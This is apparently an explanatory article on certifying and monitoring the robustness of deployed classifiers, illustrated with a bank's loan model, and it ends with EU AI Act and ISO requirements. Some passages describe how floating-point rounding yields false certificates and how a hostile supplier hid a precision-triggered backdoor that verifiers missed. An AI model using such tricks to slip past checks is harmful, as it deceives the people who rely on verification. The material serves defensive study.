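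One test of FairMon used the content moderation decisions that the Google Play Store reported to a European Union database in December 2025. Automated systems made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. Running counts are enough to detect this pattern, but finding two nearly identical German posts that got different decisions would require storing the posts.

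## What each result supports about a deployed model

A local certificate, a global proof and a monitor's log can support different claims about a deployed classifier. Some of these results imply others, but only if they use the same distances and tolerances. For example, a local certificate with ε = 0.02 does not contradict a monitor that finds a violation with ε = 0.05.

### Which results imply others

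All three properties forbid violating pairs, so the relations between them depend only on which pairs each one covers.

Global robustness is the same as local robustness at every input. An input is locally robust exactly when it belongs to no violating pair, so all inputs are locally robust exactly when no violating pair exists.

Global robustness also implies that every run is robust, because all the inputs in a run come from the input space. Conversely, if every possible run is robust, the classifier is globally robust, because a run could include any pair of inputs that violated global robustness, and that run would not be robust.

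A few robust runs prove much less, and they may not even be robust when combined. Suppose the bank receives 0.48 on Monday and 0.52 on Tuesday, with no other applications near them. Each day's run is robust, but the two days together contain a violating pair. To make a claim about the whole week, the bank has to search the week's decisions as a single run.

A violating pair in a run refutes global robustness. It also refutes local robustness at both inputs in the pair, because each is a counterexample for the other. When the bank rejects 0.48 and approves 0.52, its monitor finds the kind of counterexample that an attack on either input would search for, without extra queries to the classifier.

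Local certificates can also prove that a run is robust if each close pair in the run contains at least one locally robust input, since such an input cannot belong to a violating pair. For example, if a run contains 0.44 and 0.48, the certificate for 0.44 shows that they do not form a violating pair, even though the classifier is not locally robust at 0.48. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The bank rejects both 0.46 and 0.48, so they do not form a violating pair, although the classifier is locally robust at neither.

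One local certificate and one robust run do not imply each other. The certificate for 0.70 still holds if the run also contains 0.48 and 0.52, which form a violating pair. Conversely, the run 0.20, 0.48, 0.70, 0.90 is robust even though the classifier is not locally robust at 0.48.

Gupta and colleagues call the runtime property weaker than local and global robustness because those also cover inputs that may never appear. This is true of global robustness and of local robustness at every input in the run, but not of local robustness at a single input, which does not cover pairs among the other inputs.

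If the input space is infinite, a robust run does not guarantee that the classifier is globally robust. The proof changes the classifier's outputs on a pair of close inputs that the run does not contain, so that the two outputs differ too much. The changed classifier produces the same run but is not globally robust.

The proof requires two close inputs, at least one of which is not in the run. An infinite input space doesn't guarantee such a pair. If the inputs are all the whole numbers and ε is 0.5, no two different inputs are close, so every classifier is globally robust regardless of its runs. The loan example always has such a pair, because the range from 0 to 1 divides into 20 intervals of width 0.05, at least one of which contains infinitely many inputs, while a run contains only finitely many. The same reasoning works for any infinite set of inputs with a fixed number of numerical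 features and a limited range for each, so the theorem holds in most practical cases.

| Result | What follows | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier is globally robust | Every input is locally robust and every run is robust | Wrong decisions |
| The classifier is locally robust at x | No violating pair contains x | Violating pairs elsewhere, including among the neighbours of x |
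| One run is robust | No two inputs in that run form a violating pair | Violating pairs with at least one input outside the run |
| One run contains a violating pair | The classifier is not globally robust, and not locally robust at either input | Either decision may be the correct one |

### How little a run without violations can mean

Suppose again that loan applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two random applicants have a 0.0975 probability of being close and a 0.0025 probability of forming a violating pair. A hundred decisions contain 4,950 pairs, so on average about 483 pairs are close and 12 of them are violations. But about 4% of such runs contain no violations, because the nearest applicants on either side of the threshold are more than 0.05 apart.

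Now suppose the bank records nine more features that have no effect on its decisions. They are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the bank uses the L∞ distance. Two applicants are then close only if they are within 0.05 of each other in all ten features. The classifier is no better, since local robustness still fails for a tenth of applicants. But violating pairs are now so rare that the bank needs about a million decisions to expect one.

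| Features, including the relevant one | Decisions needed to expect one violating pair | Close pairs expected by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 | 39 |
| 2 | 91 | 39 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 39 |

The last column stays the same because irrelevant features make close pairs rarer but don't change the share that are violations, which is one in 39. The number of close pairs is therefore a much better measure of how thoroughly a run has tested the classifier than the number of decisions. With ten features, a run of 10,000 decisions has less than a 0.5% chance of containing a close pair, so the monitor would almost certainly report nothing, whichever classifier the bank used.

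Real applicants tend to cluster, and their features are correlated, so close pairs are usually more common than in this example. The bank can count them, since its monitor has to find close inputs anyway. A report of no violations should include this count, excluding exact duplicates, which always get the same output from a deterministic classifier. It should also give the number of applicants in those pairs, because 483 close pairs among 100 applicants are not independent tests.

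A monitor can also miss an attack that consists of a single input. Suppose an applicant at 0.48 alters some documents to reach 0.51. The monitor raises an alarm only if the bank has already rejected an applicant at 0.46 or above but below 0.50. Otherwise, the bank approves the loan without an alarm. A local check at 0.51 would have shown immediately that a small change could reverse the decision.

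Other kinds of monitor can judge an input without comparing it to earlier ones. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe three, which they apply to a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An operational design domain monitor checks whether the system is working under the conditions that its designers intended, such as the expected weather or lighting.
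- An out-of-distribution monitor rejects inputs that differ too much from the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs in the model's internal values or outputs that its answer may be wrong.

These monitors complement a robustness monitor but do not fully close the gap. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an input's unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to errors, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The first two monitors would probably not flag the altered application at 0.51. The third might flag it because the classifier's confidence is low, with the bank's program computing a probability p(x) of 0.60.

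### Differences between the verified model and the deployed program

A verifier usually proves a statement about one network with fixed weights and exact arithmetic. The deployed program may differ from that network, and some differences can make the certificate false.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Suppose the bank's program rounds each applicant's number to one decimal place before applying the threshold. The classifier is locally robust at 0.44, because it rejects every number from 0.39 to 0.49. But the complete program rounds 0.44 to 0.4 and rejects it, and rounds 0.46 to 0.5 and approves it. The classifier's certificate therefore doesn't hold for the complete program.

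The monitor has the same problem if it reads the rounded numbers. It then compares 0.4 and 0.5, which are not close, and misses the violation. A monitor should therefore record inputs before any preprocessing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) lists other problems that can occur at this stage, including wrong formats, missing values, corrupted data and bugs in the data preparation program.

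Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to make it smaller and faster. At (0.48, 0.10), the two-neuron network is locally robust with ε = 0.05, because its output stays between 0.86 and 1.06, above the threshold of 0.85. If the deployed version can only store multiples of 1/8, the threshold becomes 0.875. The network still classifies (0.48, 0.10) as "yes", since the output there is 0.96, but it now classifies (0.43, 0.10) as "no", since the output there is 0.86. The remedy is to verify the network after quantizing it.

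Retraining changes the weights, so every certificate must be proved again for the new version. Data drift, a change in the inputs that the system receives, often prompts retraining. Drift alone does not make a local or global certificate false, but the inputs that a local certificate covers may become less common.

All three definitions assume that a classifier always gives the same output for the same input. Randomized smoothing does not guarantee this, and neither does a program that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Two identical applications can then get different labels and form a violating pair at distance 0. A certificate for such a program has to cover every output the program might give for each input, or state the probability of an exception.

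A monitor that reads the original inputs and the final decisions avoids most of these gaps because it observes the deployed program itself, but it only finds violations that occur.

### Certificates that failed because of rounding

Most computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart. Suppose the bank's program adds 1,000,000 to each applicant's number and then subtracts it. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds the number to the nearest sixteenth. An applicant at 0.47 becomes 0.50 and gets a loan, so the certificate for 0.44 is false again.

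In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. From each of two datasets, they took 32 images that the verifier had proved robust, and darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then searched within the tolerance around each darkened image for the image that came closest to changing the label, and made tiny random changes to it.

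The researchers ran the networks in five standard ways on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. A fast GPU method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these 82 cases.

A looser verifier, CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, so its looseness gave some protection. Jia and Rinard could still defeat it with a network designed for the purpose. They also warn against proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999. Such a margin guarantees nothing without a bound on the rounding errors.

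In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at L2 tolerances of about 0.000002 or less. A search of the test images found no false certificates at the usual tolerances.

Murray then changed the digit classifier much as in the loan example, by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. At a tolerance of 0.3, the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, because Murray found another image within the tolerance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to networks for clothing images and CIFAR-10 produced at least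 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively. There may be more, since the search can miss cases.

The results suggest that rounding is a minor concern for a network that the bank trained itself, and that preprocessing is more likely to cause trouble. Rounding is a serious concern if the network comes from a supplier the bank does not trust.

A hostile supplier can make a network fail when its arithmetic precision changes, which is much worse than creating a few false certificates. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a switch inside a digit classifier. The switch calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 32-bit arithmetic cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. One version of the network classified 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

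Another version's output depended on the order of additions. Running the same software on a graphics processor, it classified 98.11% of the digits correctly when it received them ten at a time and 0.11% when it received them one at a time. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested detected this switch, but none detected the one based on precision.

Several methods can make certificates hold for the deployed arithmetic. Murray built a certifier that bounds how far rounding can move a network's scores anywhere within ε of an input, and requires a margin large enough to cover this rounding error too. It takes milliseconds per input, and the extra requirement eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10. The mathematical theory has a computer-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it has not been formally verified. Szász and colleagues recommend fixing the order of operations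 in deployment and having the verifier follow the same order and precision. Jia and Rinard suggest quantizing a network coarsely enough that rounding its results to the nearest permitted value removes all numerical error.

### Consistent decisions can still be wrong

A classifier that gives every input the same label passes all three checks. A more realistic failure is a misplaced threshold. If the bank should approve everyone at 0.40 or above, it is wrong to reject the applicant at 0.44, even though that decision is locally robust.

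The backdoored digit classifier could also pass a runtime check. If its switch relabeled every 3 as an 8 and every other digit just as consistently, two similar images would still get the same label, though a wrong one, and the monitor would detect no more violations than before.

Robustness results can support claims about correctness if somebody supplies correct labels. If an expert confirms that the classifier is right about x and that every input within ε of x should get the same label, a local certificate at x proves that the classifier is right about all of them. Similarly, if both applicants in a violating pair should get the same answer, the bank has made at least one mistake. Ten such pairs with no applicants in common show that there are at least ten mistakes, but not which decisions were wrong.

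### Certifying each input as it arrives

The bank can run a local verifier on every new application and decide automatically only if it finds a proof. Leino and colleagues point out that a classifier with built-in abstention does the same thing in practice. For each application, the combined system works as follows:

1. The classifier chooses a label.
2. The verifier tries to prove the classifier locally robust at this input with a tolerance of ε/2, which is 0.025 in the loan example.
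3. If the proof succeeds, the bank uses the label. If it fails or takes too long, a loan officer decides.
4. The monitor stores the application and the final decision, and compares them with all earlier ones.

Local checks with a tolerance of ε/2 ensure that no two automatic decisions form a violating pair at ε, for the same reason as in Leino and colleagues' construction. An "unknown" from the verifier does not weaken this guarantee, but it sends one more application to the loan officer.

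Most verifiers are too slow for step 2, but a certifier based on Lipschitz constants, such as Murray's, is fast enough for many systems. Another option, which Calzavara and colleagues describe, is to calculate in advance a region where the classifier is locally robust. The program then only has to check whether each new input lies in that region.

If the certificates are valid for the deployed program, the monitor should never find a violation between two automatic decisions. The monitor is still worth running because the meaning of an alarm depends on who made the decisions.

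| Who made the two decisions | What an alarm suggests |
| --- | --- |
| The classifier made both | A certificate is false, the deployed program differs from the verified model, or the bank changed the classifier in between |
| The classifier made one and a loan officer the other | The classifier and the officer apply different standards |
| Loan officers made both | The officers are inconsistent, or know something about the applicants that the distance leaves out |

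For example, if a loan officer approved the applicant at 0.476, the monitor would report the classifier's rejection at 0.474, although global robustness with abstention allows this pair.

Using the full ε for the local checks makes the monitor a stronger test of the certificates. Leino and colleagues prove that two locally robust inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. The monitor can therefore search for contradictions between automatic decisions up to 2ε apart, which gives it more pairs to compare. However, the loan officer has to decide every application from 0.45 up to 0.55, a range twice as wide as with ε/2.

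The combination cannot stop an attacker from causing abstentions. An attacker who cannot turn a rejection into an approval could still push applications into the uncertain range and overload the loan officers, so the bank should also monitor how often the classifier abstains.

### A sample claim for each property

The following claims are about version 3 of an imaginary bank's classifier. In all of them, the distance is the difference between two applicants' numbers, ε is 0.05, and any change between approval and rejection counts as too large.

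- Local robustness: "Version 3 approves every application from 0.65 to 0.75, so its approval of the applicant at 0.70 is locally robust. The proof covers the deployed program, including its preprocessing and 32-bit arithmetic."
- Global robustness: "Version 3 abstains from 0.475 up to, but not including, 0.525. It never approves one application and rejects another within 0.05 of it, anywhere from 0 to 1. It abstained on 104 of 2,000 test applications."
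- Runtime robustness: "On 3 March, version 3 decided five applications, at 0.20, 0.47, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.44. One of the ten pairs was close, and the classifier rejected both applicants in it. The run is runtime robust."

Each claim includes the detail most likely to change a reader's opinion of it. The local claim includes whether the proof covers the deployed program. The global claim comes with the abstention rate, without which it would mean little. The runtime claim includes the number of pairs of close inputs that tested the classifier that day, which was only one.

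A certified accuracy for a deployed model should be reported with the norm, the number of test inputs, the share on which the verifier timed out, and the verifier's name and version. It is fair to say that the verifier proved 66% of test images both correctly classified and locally robust, but not to shorten this to "the model is 66% robust", which sounds like a claim about future images.

### What the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029-2 ask for

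Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set these later dates and mentions delays in preparing technical standards.

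The EU AI Act does not name local, global or runtime robustness, and it sets no distance or tolerance. The European Commission's summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* says that systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults. Paragraph 5 of the article, reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, also requires measures, where appropriate, "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as adversarial examples.

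Each property can supply evidence for a different part of these requirements:

- Local certificates on representative inputs can show resilience to small errors in the data, if ε matches the size of the errors that the bank expects.
- Global robustness with abstention, or a local check on every arriving input, can help to prevent attacks that use small changes.
- A monitor can help to detect such attacks and to show consistent performance after deployment, subject to the number of close pairs it has seen.

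None of this evidence would be enough alone, because Article 15 also covers accuracy and attacks on the training data. How much evidence is enough is also unclear. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The Act presumes that a system which follows harmonised standards meets the corresponding requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and that the others were still in development.

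ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which means using mathematical proofs instead of tests alone. Local and global certificates are the natural evidence for it. A monitor's log is unsuitable because it records only what happened in a run, which is not proof of how the network behaves on other inputs. The standard is not yet harmonised under the AI Act, so a bank that follows it still has to show separately that it complies with Article 15.
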